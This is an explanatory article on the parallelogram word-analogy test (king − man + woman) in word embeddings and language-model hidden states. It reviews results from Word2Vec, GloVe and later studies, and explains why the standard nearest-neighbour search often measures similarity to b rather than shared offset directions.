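# Parallelogram word analogies in language-model embeddings: what nearest-neighbour tests can and cannot show

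## What is the parallelogram test, and what claim does it test?

The parallelogram test checks whether word vectors, the lists of numbers that many language models use to represent words, reflect analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". A researcher subtracts the vector for *man* from the vector for *woman*, adds the difference to the vector for *king*, and searches for the word whose vector lies closest to the result. If that word is *queen*, the analogy counts as solved. The test became famous in 2013 with a new generation of word vectors, and researchers now also run it on the internal activations of large language models. They often take a high score as evidence that a model stores a relation, such as male to female or country to capital, as a direction in space.

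### Word vectors, cosine similarity and offsets

The simplest word vectors are counts of how often a word appears near other words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give Wikipedia counts for words appearing near *pie*, *data* and *computer*. *Cherry* gets (442, 8, 2), *digital* gets (5, 1683, 1670) and *information* gets (5, 3982, 3325). As points in three-dimensional space, *digital* and *information* lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, and *cherry* lies in a very different one. These counts capture something about meaning because words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, a regularity linguists call the distributional hypothesis.

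Learned vectors are more compact and harder to interpret. Word2Vec, the best-known of the 2013 programs, starts with a random vector for each word and adjusts the vectors to predict which words occur near each other. Each vector usually has between 50 and 1,000 numbers, none of which has a clear meaning on its own.

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

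cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the dot product (multiply matching coordinates and add the results) and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. On the counts above, *information* has a cosine of 0.996 with *digital* and 0.018 with *cherry*. Without dividing by the lengths, frequent words would tend to score higher because their count vectors tend to be longer. A vector divided by its own length is a unit vector, and the cosine of two unit vectors equals their dot product.

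An offset is the difference between the vectors of two words, such as *woman* − *man*. It has a length and a direction, and Peterson, Chen and Griffiths point out in *Parallelograms revisited* that these fully describe the relationship between two points in a geometric space. If words are only points, a relation between two of them could hardly be anything except their offset.

### The procedure

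The notation a : a\* :: b : b\* reads "a is to a\* as b is to b\*". The words a, a\* and b are the question words, and b\* is the word to find. In man : woman :: king : queen, the question words are *man*, *woman* and *king*. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, set out the test as follows:

1. Divide every word's vector by its length, so that all of them are unit vectors.
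2. Compute the target y = b + a\* − a.
3. Compute the cosine between y and the vector of every word in the vocabulary.
4. Return the word with the highest cosine (in most later work, after barring the question words as answers). The answer is correct if this word is b\*.

The score is the percentage of questions for which the correct word ranks first. Mikolov and colleagues searched a vocabulary of 82,000 words, so random guessing would score a small fraction of a percent. They called the procedure the vector offset method, and it is also commonly called 3CosAdd.

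A little algebra shows what the search rewards. The length of y is the same for every candidate x, so ranking candidates by cosine with y is the same as ranking them by

x · b + x · a\* − x · a

The answer is the word with the highest total of similarity to *king*, similarity to *woman* and dissimilarity to *man*. A word can have the highest total mostly because it is very close to b, even if the other terms contribute little.

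### A worked example

In an invented two-dimensional space, the first coordinate runs from commoner to royal and the second from male to female. *Man* is at (1, 0), *woman* at (1, 1), *king* at (3, 0) and *queen* at (3, 1). The offset from *man* to *woman* is (0, 1). Adding it to *king* gives (3, 1), the position of *queen*.

```
 1 |   woman (1,1) ------------ queen (3,1)
   |        |                        |
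 0 |   man (1,0) -------------- king (3,0)
```

The four words are the corners of a parallelogram, which in this example is a rectangle. Both upright sides are the offset (0, 1), and both level sides are the offset (2, 0). Swapping *woman* and *king* in b + a\* − a leaves the sum unchanged, so man : king :: woman : queen has the same target as man : woman :: king : queen. A correct answer therefore counts as much for a royalty offset as for a gender offset.

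So far the example has skipped step 1. Putting it back changes the outcome:

| Word | Original vector | Cosine with target (3, 1) | Unit vector | Cosine with target (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 0) | 0.95 | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| woman | (1, 1) | 0.89 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.00 |
| king | (3, 0) | 0.95 | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| queen | (3, 1) | 1.00 | (0.95, 0.32) | 0.89 |

The vectors for *man* and *king* differ only in length, so they become identical when scaled to unit length and cancel out of *king* − *man* + *woman*. The target is then the vector for *woman*, and the test returns *woman*. *Queen* comes second, and ranks first only if the experimenter excludes the words in the question.

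The two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem, since with hundreds of coordinates two different words will hardly ever lie on exactly the same line through the origin. Still, step 1 can distort a perfect parallelogram among the original vectors. In the example, the two gender offsets remain nearly parallel after step 1, with a cosine of 0.97, but one is now more than twice as long as the other (0.77 against 0.32), which is enough to make the search fail.

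### The idea in 1973

Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) proposed the arithmetic four decades before Word2Vec, in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, as a theory of how people solve analogies. They used a map of animal names from the psychologist Nancy Henley, who had asked people to rate the dissimilarity of every pair among 30 mammals from 0 to 10. A scaling program then placed the animals in three dimensions so that distances matched the ratings, and the axes seemed to represent size, ferocity and humanness. In Rumelhart and Abrahamson's theory, the ideal answer to A : B :: C : ? is at the point C + B − A, and people are more likely to choose an available answer the closer it is to that point.

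They tested this on 35 students with 30 problems such as rat : pig :: goat : ?, where the options were *chimpanzee*, *cow*, *rabbit* and *sheep*. The students gave 70.9% of their first choices to the animal nearest the ideal point (*cow*, for the goat problem), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A second experiment tested a stricter prediction, that two different analogies with the same ideal point should draw the same pattern of answers. They mostly did, although the differences were somewhat larger than chance would produce (a summed chi-squared of 109.7 on 60 degrees of freedom), and two comparisons supplied much of the excess. In a third experiment, students learned three made-up animals only from analogies, then rated how different each was from the real animals. Their ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with the distances on Henley's map.

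This is decent evidence for a theory of how people judge animals, but it applies less well to the modern test than the shared formula suggests. The students chose from four options, which the experimenters had spaced at increasing distances from the ideal point. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, distinguish selecting an answer from generating one, which also requires retrieval. Searching through 82,000 words is much closer to generating. The animals in the first experiment's questions were also drawn at random, so a pair like rat : pig does not stand for a named relation such as "capital of". The students' success is therefore not evidence either way on whether many pairs in one relation share an offset.

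Rumelhart and Abrahamson asked where the word *animal* would go on a map of animals, found no good answer, and said that their model was not completely general. In 2020, Peterson and colleagues tested the parallelogram rule with modern word vectors and a large set of human completions. The rule predicted the most common answers fairly well, but a simpler rule based on word similarity better predicted the full spread of people's answers.

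Nobody built analogies into either the 1973 map or Word2Vec. Both arrange words by similarity alone, so people were surprised that offsets worked at all.

### Static embeddings and hidden states

Word2Vec gives each word one vector, which is the same in every sentence. Such vectors are called static embeddings. The transformer, the standard architecture for large language models, also uses static embeddings, but only as a starting point.

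A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each one in the embedding matrix, a table with one vector per token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, which Jurafsky and Martin put at 12 to 96 or more. Each layer adds to a token's vector, using attention to draw on information from the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state, and it depends on context. For example, the hidden state for *bank* after "I walked along the pond" differs from the one for *bank* in a sentence about a loan. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

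The 2013 procedure can be applied directly to the input table, but with hidden states the experimenter must first choose which vector represents each word. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, put "She travelled to" before every place name, ran the text through the 2023 language model Llama-2-7b, and kept the hidden state of the name's last token at a chosen layer. They then checked whether *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* had *Beijing* as its nearest neighbour among the words in that task, a far smaller pool than a full vocabulary. They ran the test on the original hidden states and again after a transformation that, in effect, projects them onto a subspace (a lower-dimensional part of the vector space). They took the higher accuracy after the transformation as evidence that such subspaces "exhibit coherent semantic structure".

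### Three claims

That phrase could mean several things, and so could most descriptions of a good parallelogram score. At least three claims are in play:

1. Retrieval: the partner can be found. Given the vectors for a, a\* and b, the arithmetic picks out b\*.
2. Shared direction: pairs in the same relation have nearly parallel offsets, so that one direction leads from country to capital whichever country one starts from.
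3. Use: the model computes with that direction. When it produces *Beijing*, the country-to-capital direction is part of how it gets there, and changing the hidden state along that direction would change the answer.

The parallelogram test measures retrieval, but people usually cite it as evidence that word pairs share a direction or that the model uses that direction. The term "linear representation" makes it easy to overstate the result. It means that a concept is encoded as a direction and that moving along the direction changes the concept, so a writer who uses the term because of a parallelogram score is claiming more than retrieval.

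If *queen* − *king* equalled *woman* − *man* exactly, then b + a\* − a would equal b\* exactly, and the search would almost certainly find it (leaving aside the complication from step 1). Equal offsets would therefore explain a high score, which is a reason to infer a shared direction from successful retrieval. But a high score could have other explanations, since b\* only has to beat the other candidates, and *queen* may do so mainly by being close to *king*. Mikolov and colleagues assumed the common offset rather than deriving it from the score. They introduced the method with the words "we assume relationships are present as vector offsets" and took the offset to be constant across all pairs in a relation. A wrong answer doesn't rule out a shared direction either, since in the worked example with unit vectors the offsets were almost parallel and the top word was still wrong.

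The test is further from showing that a model uses this arithmetic. The researcher's own code does the adding and subtracting, on vectors copied out of the network. For Word2Vec the claim barely makes sense, because the program has no step that answers analogy questions. A transformer can answer them, so the claim is meaningful there, but the test never alters the model's computation to see whether the output changes. Feucht and colleagues did compare the arithmetic with Llama's own answers after five worked examples in the prompt, and the two were about equally accurate on capital cities. But two methods can be equally accurate and work differently, so this result does not show how Llama finds a capital.

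Sometimes the vectors come from outside the model under discussion. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, had six language models complete 846 analogies and found that the models' completions fitted parallelograms better than people's did. They measured the fit in GloVe, a set of static embeddings published in 2014, so their finding is about which words the models chose. They say they did not investigate whether the models' own representations have the same structure.

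## What did the Word2Vec-era results show?

The king and queen example came from a recurrent neural network, not from Word2Vec. A recurrent neural network is an older kind of language model that reads text one word at a time, updates a running summary of the text so far with each word, and predicts the next word. Mikolov and colleagues trained such networks on 320 million words of broadcast news and took their word vectors from the input weights, which hold one column of numbers per word.

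They built a set of 8,000 questions to measure how well the offset method worked. They tagged 267 million words of newspaper text by part of speech and picked 100 of the most frequent words in each of four groups: comparative adjectives, plural nouns, possessive nouns and base-form verbs. They then matched each word at random with five others from its group. This gave 1,000 questions for each of eight grammatical relations, such as good : better :: rough : ? and see : saw :: return : ?. None of the questions is about gender, royalty or capital cities, so the example that made the method famous did not count towards this score.

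The best vectors, which had 1,600 numbers per word and combined several networks, answered 39.6% of the questions correctly. On the same text, the best vectors from latent semantic analysis (LSA), an established method that compresses a large table of word counts, scored 16.5%. The gap was much smaller with 80 numbers per word, where the network vectors scored 16.2% and the LSA vectors 12.8%. The best network vectors got 62.2% of the verb questions right, but only 29.2% of the noun questions and 23.9% of the adjective questions.

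Mikolov and colleagues also tested relations of meaning, using a task from the 2012 SemEval competition. Each relation comes with three or four example pairs, such as clothing : shirt, and the system has to rank other pairs, such as dish : bowl, by how well they fit the relation. Across 69 relations, their ranking had an average Spearman correlation of 0.275 with the reference ranking (1 would be perfect agreement), against 0.230 for the best earlier system. This was an improvement for vectors that nobody had tuned for the task, but the correlation is still weak. The task also supplies both words in each pair, so the system never had to find a word.

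### The Word2Vec questions and the 75% score

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the two models that became Word2Vec. CBOW predicts a word from its neighbours, and skip-gram predicts the neighbours from the word. Both leave out the hidden layer that made earlier networks slow, so they can train on billions of words.

The same paper introduced the test now called the Google analogy set. It has 19,544 questions, of which 8,869 are semantic, in five categories, and 10,675 are syntactic, in nine. The researchers wrote lists of word pairs by hand and then combined pairs from the same list to make questions. For example, 68 American cities and their states produced about 2,500 questions. The whole set therefore uses only a few hundred pairs, and one word with a badly placed vector can cause errors on dozens of questions.

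The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected word exactly, so synonyms were marked wrong. They also excluded the question words from the possible answers, stating in parentheses that "we discard the input question words during this search". Their figures are therefore standard scores in the sense used here, and the worked example with *woman* and *queen* shows how much the result can depend on this exclusion.

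Trained on the same text with 640 numbers per word, the recurrent network scored 9% on the semantic questions and 36% on the syntactic ones, while skip-gram scored 55% and 59%. The best model overall, a skip-gram with 1,000 numbers per word trained on 6 billion words, reached 65.6%. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) reached up to 61% with only 300 numbers per word and a billion words of training text. They used a training method that needed less computation, and again excluded the question words as possible answers.

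In the first Word2Vec paper, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points when Mikolov and colleagues averaged the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one. This gain is consistent with two explanations. The offsets may share a common direction, in which case averaging would reduce the noise peculiar to each pair. But averaging also shortens the offset when the pairs disagree, which moves the target back towards b. That could raise accuracy too, because the correct answer is often already one of b's nearest neighbours.

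A year later, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, reported 75.0% accuracy on the same questions (81.9% on the semantic part and 69.3% on the syntactic part) after training on 42 billion words of web text. GloVe fits word vectors directly to a table of how often words occur near each other. In a closer comparison, with 6 billion words of training text and 300 numbers per word for every model, GloVe scored 71.7%, skip-gram 69.1% and CBOW 65.7%.

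Pennington and colleagues also found that models trained on Wikipedia had higher semantic scores than models trained on a larger collection of news, probably because many of the questions are about cities and countries and Wikipedia has an article on most of them.

### The test as a sum of three similarities

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that one can write the search without any offset. As the first section worked out, it ranks candidates by x · b + x · a\* − x · a. For unit vectors each of these dot products is a cosine, so the answer is the word x that maximises

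cos(x, a\*) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, b)

Without unit-length vectors, each cosine would be multiplied by the length of its question word's vector, so the longest vector would count most.

Each term compares the candidate with a single question word, so none compares two offsets. Levy and Goldberg thought this made the method's success "much less puzzling", because a word that is like *king*, like *woman* and unlike *man* is quite likely to be *queen*.

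They also tested the offsets more directly, with a search they called PairDirection. It picks the word x that maximises

cos(x − b, a\* − a)

so that the only thing that matters is whether the step from b to x points the same way as the step from a to a\*. With Word2Vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, accuracy on the 8,000 grammatical questions fell from 53.98% to 9.26%, and on the Google set it fell from 62.70% to 14.51%. Levy and Goldberg's explanation is that direction alone lets in words that are far from b. For man : woman :: king : ?, it is likely to find something female but not necessarily something royal.

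These low scores are evidence against the strongest version of the shared-direction claim, that all pairs in a relation have the same offset, as Mikolov and colleagues had assumed. If they did, the offset from *king* to *queen* would have a cosine of 1 with the offset from *man* to *woman*, and PairDirection would almost never fail. The scores are compatible with a weaker version, in which the offsets are fairly parallel on average. PairDirection answers a question correctly only if the offset to the true partner is better aligned than the offset to every other word in a vocabulary of 189,533, so it can still fail when the weaker version is true.

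The SemEval task does not involve searching the whole vocabulary for an answer, and there PairDirection did better than the ordinary method, scoring 44.77% against 38.49%. Levy and Goldberg also found, through their own tests and by writing to the researchers, that the 2013 SemEval result had come from PairDirection, although the 2013 paper described the ordinary method. The paper's two headline results therefore came from different formulas, and only the SemEval result depended on direction alone.

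### The same regularities in plain counts

Levy and Goldberg then asked whether neural training was needed. They gave every word a very long vector with one entry for each context, meaning a particular word at a particular position up to two places away. Each entry held the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the word and the context, which is the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance predicts, with negative values set to zero. They built these vectors without a neural network, and each entry has a clear meaning. For *king*, the three strongest contexts are all names of monarchs.

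With the ordinary search, these count vectors did worse than Word2Vec, at 45.05% on the Google set. Levy and Goldberg traced part of the gap to the way the sum works. In London : England :: Baghdad : ?, the search returned *Mosul*, a city, instead of *Iraq*. The cosines for the count vectors show why:

| Candidate | with *England* | with *London* | with *Baghdad* | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
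| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

*Iraq* is over half as similar again to *England* as *Mosul* is, since both are countries, but the numbers are so small that the similarity to *Baghdad* swamps them. Levy and Goldberg's remedy was to multiply instead of add:

cos(x, b) · cos(x, a\*) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

The small constant prevents division by zero. (Word2Vec cosines can be negative, so for those vectors they first rescaled every cosine to lie between 0 and 1.) In a product it is the ratios that count, and *Iraq* wins. They called this variant 3CosMul, and it closed the gap between the two kinds of vector:

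| Search | Vectors | Grammatical questions | Google set | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3CosAdd | Word2Vec | 53.98% | 62.70% | 38.49% |
| 3CosAdd | Counts | 29.04% | 45.05% | 38.54% |
| PairDirection | Word2Vec | 9.26% | 14.51% | 44.77% |
| PairDirection | Counts | 0.66% | 0.75% | 45.19% |
| 3CosMul | Word2Vec | 59.09% | 66.72% | 38.67% |
| 3CosMul | Counts | 56.83% | 68.24% | 38.37% |

Levy and Goldberg concluded that neural training preserves patterns already in the co-occurrence counts and does not discover new ones. The multiplicative search did not improve results in general, though. Pennington and colleagues found that it did worse on their own vectors in almost all their experiments.

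The breakdown by category shows how uneven the totals are. These are the 3CosMul scores:

| Relation | Example | Word2Vec | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, common countries | Athens : Greece :: Oslo : Norway | 91% | 99% |
| Nationality adjectives | Switzerland : Swiss :: Cambodia : Cambodian | 89% | 91% |
| Comparatives | great : greater :: tough : tougher | 86% | 78% |
| Capitals, whole world | Astana : Kazakhstan :: Harare : Zimbabwe | 78% | 93% |
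| Man to woman | brother : sister :: grandson : granddaughter | 76% | 60% |
| Plural nouns | mouse : mice :: dollar : dollars | 72% | 76% |
| Plural verbs | work : works :: speak : speaks | 71% | 56% |
| Past tense | walking : walked :: swimming : swam | 66% | 49% |
| Present participles | think : thinking :: read : reading | 63% | 65% |
| City to state | Chicago : Illinois :: Stockton : California | 57% | 65% |
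| Superlatives | easy : easiest :: lucky : luckiest | 57% | 63% |
| Opposites | possibly : impossibly :: ethical : unethical | 37% | 29% |
| Adjective to adverb | apparent : apparently :: rapid : rapidly | 24% | 14% |
| Currencies | Angola : kwanza :: Iran : rial | 15% | 11% |

With the Word2Vec vectors, the search wrongly returned *Fresno* 82 times on the city-to-state questions, and repeated default answers of this kind made up 39% of all errors. On the grammatical questions, the search was over ten times more likely to find the right word in the wrong inflection than the right inflection of the wrong word. The offset is supposed to supply the inflection and b the word, so most of these errors were in the part the offset was meant to supply.

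### A broader set of relations

The high totals owed a lot to the choice of questions. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, pointed out that two of the Google categories test the same relation, country and capital, and together make up 56.72% of the semantic questions. They built the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) as a more balanced alternative. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, ten relations in each of four types:

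- inflection, the grammatical forms of a word (student : students, follow : followed);
- derivation, new words made with prefixes and suffixes (life : lifeless, create : recreate);
- lexicographic relations, the kind a dictionary or thesaurus records (cat : feline, car : engine, sofa : couch);
- encyclopedic relations, which are facts about the world (Athens : Greece, dog : bark, blood : red).

BATS is more lenient than the Google set in one respect, because it accepts several answers where several are right. Its grammatical relations also leave out words that can be more than one part of speech, such as *walks*.

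Gladkova and colleagues trained GloVe on about 5 billion words and ran the same vectors on both sets. The score was 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS. They also tested vectors made by compressing a table of PMI values, which averaged 22.1% on BATS, and published the score for every relation. Averaging those scores within each type gives a rough picture:

| Type | Average | Highest-scoring relations |
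|---|---|---|
| Inflection | about 45% | regular plurals, infinitive to participle (71% each) |
| Encyclopedic | about 20% | capitals (77%), country to language (28%), male to female (25%) |
| Lexicographic | about 11% | antonyms such as up : down (33%) |
| Derivation | about 10% | verbs with *re-* (24%) |

Five of the 40 relations, including animal to young and animal to shelter, scored below 3%, and three of those scores rounded to zero. GloVe did better on most relations, but the easy and hard ones were much the same.

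Montalvão (2022), in *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests*, found a similar drop with publicly available GloVe vectors. He used a smoothed accuracy based on the right answer's rank, which penalises very low ranks more than an ordinary score does. By this measure the vectors scored 81.0% on world capitals in the Google set, but in BATS they scored 27.3% on inflection, 2.0% on encyclopedic relations and under 0.5% on the other two types.

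A low score could mean that the vectors do not encode a relation in any regular way, or that they do but the arithmetic cannot recover it. Gladkova and colleagues left both possibilities open. Some of the derived words are rare, which may also lower scores, but other derivational relations stayed hard even when their words were about as common as those in easier relations. One typical mistake suggests a problem with the search. For cherry : red :: potato : ?, their compressed-count vectors often gave *potatoes* instead of *brown*. The search excludes the question words, including *potato*, but not their plurals, so it can return a word because it is almost identical to b.

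### What people concluded

In 2013, researchers usually took the results to show much more than successful retrieval. Mikolov and colleagues wrote that a "relation-specific vector offset" characterises each relationship. The second Word2Vec paper described a linear structure that allows "precise analogical reasoning". It also reported that vectors from recurrent networks, which are highly non-linear, improved on the analogy task with more training data, and took this to suggest that non-linear models also tend towards linear structure. Pennington and colleagues cited their 75% accuracy on word analogies as evidence of "meaningful substructure" in the vector space.

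*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) still treats analogy accuracy as a measure of linear structure. It credits the 2013 result with probably helping to make linear representations a prominent idea. It compares GloVe's 75% with its score of under 30% on BATS and concludes that whether one observes linear representations depends on the model, the test set and the relation. Those two scores come from different training texts, so the 80.4% and 28.5% that Gladkova and colleagues got from one set of vectors are a cleaner comparison. In both cases, accuracy measures how often the search finds the expected word, which is not the same as linear structure.

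The evidence for retrieval is strong. Several research groups, using different texts and training methods, retrieved the right word from tens or hundreds of thousands of candidates far more often than chance, at least for inflections, capitals and nationalities. Almost all of these results are standard scores, which don't show how much of the success would remain without the offset.

The evidence for shared directions is weaker. The SemEval results suggest that direction carries some information about a relation when the candidate pairs are already given, but the PairDirection scores on the full vocabulary show that the offsets are far from identical. Mikolov and colleagues also published a plot of countries and their capitals, but it projects 1,000-dimensional vectors into two dimensions, where offsets can look more parallel than they are. None of these studies reported the average cosine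 between the offsets of pairs in the same relation, which is the obvious measure.

None of the experiments tested whether a model uses the directions. That question could have had an interesting answer only for the 2013 recurrent network, which predicted words from context. Mikolov and colleagues read vectors out of its input weights but did not put an altered vector back in to see whether the network's predictions changed.

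## How much of the score comes from the offset?

Nearly all the scores from 2013 and 2014 depend on a rule that the question words cannot be answers. The same search is still in use. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) uses 3CosAdd to compare embedding models on BATS, and *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) applies the same arithmetic and cosine ranking to sentence embeddings and to the hidden states of language models. If adding *woman* − *man* to *king* gave a vector closest to *queen*, the rule would hardly matter. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how much the rule matters and how well the search does without the offset.

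### Allowing the question words

Linzen used three sets of skip-gram vectors trained on the same text, a large web corpus plus the 2013 English Wikipedia. They differed only in whether a word's context was the two, five or ten words on each side of it. He tested them on the Google set and calculated accuracy separately for each of the 14 categories.

When he allowed every word in the vocabulary as an answer, the word nearest to b + a\* − a was b in 93% of cases, a\* in 5%, and never a. All other words, including the correct ones, made up only about 2% of answers. For debug : debugging :: scream : ?, the typical answer is therefore *scream*.

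Other vectors do better than this, although they also lose most of their score. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, ran the Google set on Word2Vec vectors trained on Google News, and accuracy fell from 74% to 21% once they allowed the question words. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, did the same with GloVe vectors of three sizes:

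| Numbers per word | Standard score | Unrestricted score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.24% | 30.43% |
| 100 | 63.19% | 33.47% |
| 300 | 71.85% | 19.42% |

The largest vectors have the best standard score and the worst unrestricted score, so the rule affects the vectors' ranking as well as their scores. When Schluter skipped scaling every vector to unit length, the largest vectors' standard score fell to 65.32% and their unrestricted score rose to 25.94%. The rise at least fits the worked example with *woman* and *queen*, where scaling spoiled a perfect parallelogram.

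In the unrestricted test, b\* often ranks just below one or two of the question words. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, tested GloVe vectors on BATS and got a standard score of 26.1% and an unrestricted score of 6.0%. When they counted a question as solved if b\* was among the top three words, the scores were 38.8% and 34.0%. b\* could rank this high because the offset moved the target some of the way towards it, or because it was one of b's nearest neighbours to begin with.

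### Searches without the offset

Linzen separated these possibilities by running simpler searches under the same rule against question words:

| Search | Target | Example for man : woman :: king : ? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | b + a\* − a | *king* + *woman* − *man* |
| Ignoring a | b + a\* | *king* + *woman* |
| Nearest neighbour of b | b | *king* |
| Opposite direction | b − (a\* − a) | *king* − *woman* + *man* |

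The search for b's nearest neighbour doesn't use the example pair, so if it finds b\*, the standard test's success on the same question is no evidence about offsets. The opposite search is a stricter check because it moves the target away from where the relation should lead.

The plural questions (banana : bananas :: dollar : ?) show the problem most clearly. With the five-word window, the nearest neighbour of b (here, "dollar") was the right answer 70% of the time, and the opposite search still scored 45%. Rogers and colleagues point out that the full test added only about 10 percentage points to the 70%. A noun and its plural occur in such similar contexts that the plural is often the noun's nearest neighbour, regardless of the offset.

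Plurals are the extreme case. Across all categories, the standard test beat both simpler searches by a good margin:

| Context window | Standard test | Margin over ignoring a | Margin over nearest neighbour of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 5 words | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 10 words | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

By subtraction, with the five-word window the nearest neighbour of b is right about 24% of the time and b + a\* about 31%. Subtracting a as well adds the remaining 29 of the 60 points. For superlatives (easy : easiest :: lucky : ?), the simpler searches did badly, so closeness cannot explain the test's success there.

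The two-word window had the lowest standard score of the three sets but the largest margins, so the standard score ranks last the set with the most evidence for consistent offsets. The two-word window did much better than the ten-word window on third-person verbs (0.70 against 0.44) and much worse on cities and states (0.42 against 0.68).

I would not read the margins as the exact share of the score due to the offset. They are too small if the offsets are also parallel on questions that the nearest neighbour gets right, as they may be. They can also be too large, because a\* − a might help just by pointing from the region of capitals towards the region of countries, without linking any capital to its own country.

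### Reversing the questions

Linzen also reversed every question. For example, debug : debugging :: scream : *screaming* became debugging : debug :: screaming : *scream*. Reversal changes the sign of both offsets, so the cosine between them stays the same. Accuracy would also stay the same if the test measured only how well the offsets agree.

Accuracy fell by 0.11 on average when the questions were reversed. The biggest drop was on US cities, from 0.69 to 0.17. Linzen attributes this to many cities sharing a state, which makes the offsets from *Sacramento* to *California* and from *Chicago* to *Illinois* unlikely to match exactly. The reversed question is also unfair because a state has many cities and the test set accepts only one. But accuracy on common capitals also fell, from 0.90 to 0.53, even though each of those countries has only one capital.

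Across categories, the change in the standard test's accuracy when the questions were reversed had a correlation of 0.72 with the change in the accuracy of simply returning b's nearest neighbour. The nearest-neighbour relation is not symmetrical. For example, *Norway* may be the nearest word to *Oslo* even though *Sweden* is nearer to *Norway* than *Oslo* is. Reversing the question leaves the offsets equally parallel but changes which words b\* must outrank.

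### Why the search returns b

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, worked out where the score comes from. Write o_a for the offset a\* − a and o_b for the offset b\* − b. The target is b + o_a, and its dot product with the right answer is

(b + o_a) · b\* = b · b\* + o_a · b\*

Since b\* = b + o_b, the last term splits in two:

(b + o_a) · b\* = b · b\* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

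With unit vectors, the first term, b · b\*, is the within-pair similarity, that is, the cosine between *king* and *queen*. The term o_a · o_b measures the agreement between the two offsets, which is what the test is supposed to be about. The remaining term, o_a · b, does not involve b\* and is the same for every candidate, so it has no effect on the ranking. (This is Levy and Goldberg's sum of three similarities in a different arrangement.)

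Fournier and colleagues averaged each term for each of the 40 BATS relations, using the Google News vectors. Within-pair similarity was large compared with the other terms. Offset similarity was positive for every relation but almost always smaller.

The same algebra shows when b\* beats b. It does so if the target has a larger dot product with b\* than with b:

(b + o_a) · b\* > (b + o_a) · b

Moving everything to the left gives (b + o_a) · o_b > 0, or

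o_a · o_b > −b · o_b

For unit vectors, b · o_b = b · b\* − b · b = cos(b, b\*) − 1. So the condition is

o_a · o_b > 1 − cos(b, b\*)

The search returns b\* rather than b only if the agreement between the offsets outweighs the distance between b and b\*. Fournier and colleagues found that on average it does not, which is why the search keeps returning b.

Their paper stops there, but one more step gives a simple rule. The squared length of o_b is |b\* − b|² = 2 − 2cos(b, b\*), so the right-hand side of the condition is half the squared length of o_b. Write θ for the angle between the offsets. If both offsets have length L, the condition becomes

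L² cos θ > L²/2, or cos θ > 1/2

So when the offsets are equally long, the predicted point is nearer to b\* than to b only if the angle between the offsets is less than 60 degrees. At 60 degrees or more, the step from b gets no more than halfway to b\*, measured along the line between them.

Suppose cos(a, a\*) and cos(b, b\*) are both 0.7 and the offsets have a cosine of 0.3. Each offset then has a squared length of 2 − 1.4 = 0.6, so their dot product is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. This is below the threshold of 1 − 0.7 = 0.30, so b wins. If both pairs have a cosine of 0.9 instead, the dot product falls to 0.06 and the threshold to 0.10, and b still wins. A closer pair makes it easier for b\* to beat all the other words, which raises the standard score, but it doesn't help b\* beat b.

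An offset cosine of 0.3 is realistic. In the Google News vectors, the average cosine between offsets in the same relation was about 0.30 for inflections and lower for the other three types of relation in BATS. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) describes the offsets as closer to perpendicular than to parallel, though more parallel than expected by chance. Individual questions vary around the average, and b\* can score higher than b when the offsets line up well. The cosine needed is lower when o_a is longer than o_b, because the general condition for unit vectors is |o_a| cos θ > |o_b|/2.

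Researchers differ on whether the offsets are too short. When Schluter allowed question words as answers, 99% of the question words returned were b, the right answer's partner. She concluded that a and a\* are often so close together that they cancel out. Rogers and colleagues similarly suggested that adding the offset barely moves b. Fournier and colleagues disagree, because o_b is about as long as o_a, and o_b is by definition long enough to get from b to b\*. They also found that the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. I think they are right. If the two offsets are equally long, their length cancels out of the 60-degree rule, so the difference in their directions keeps b ahead.

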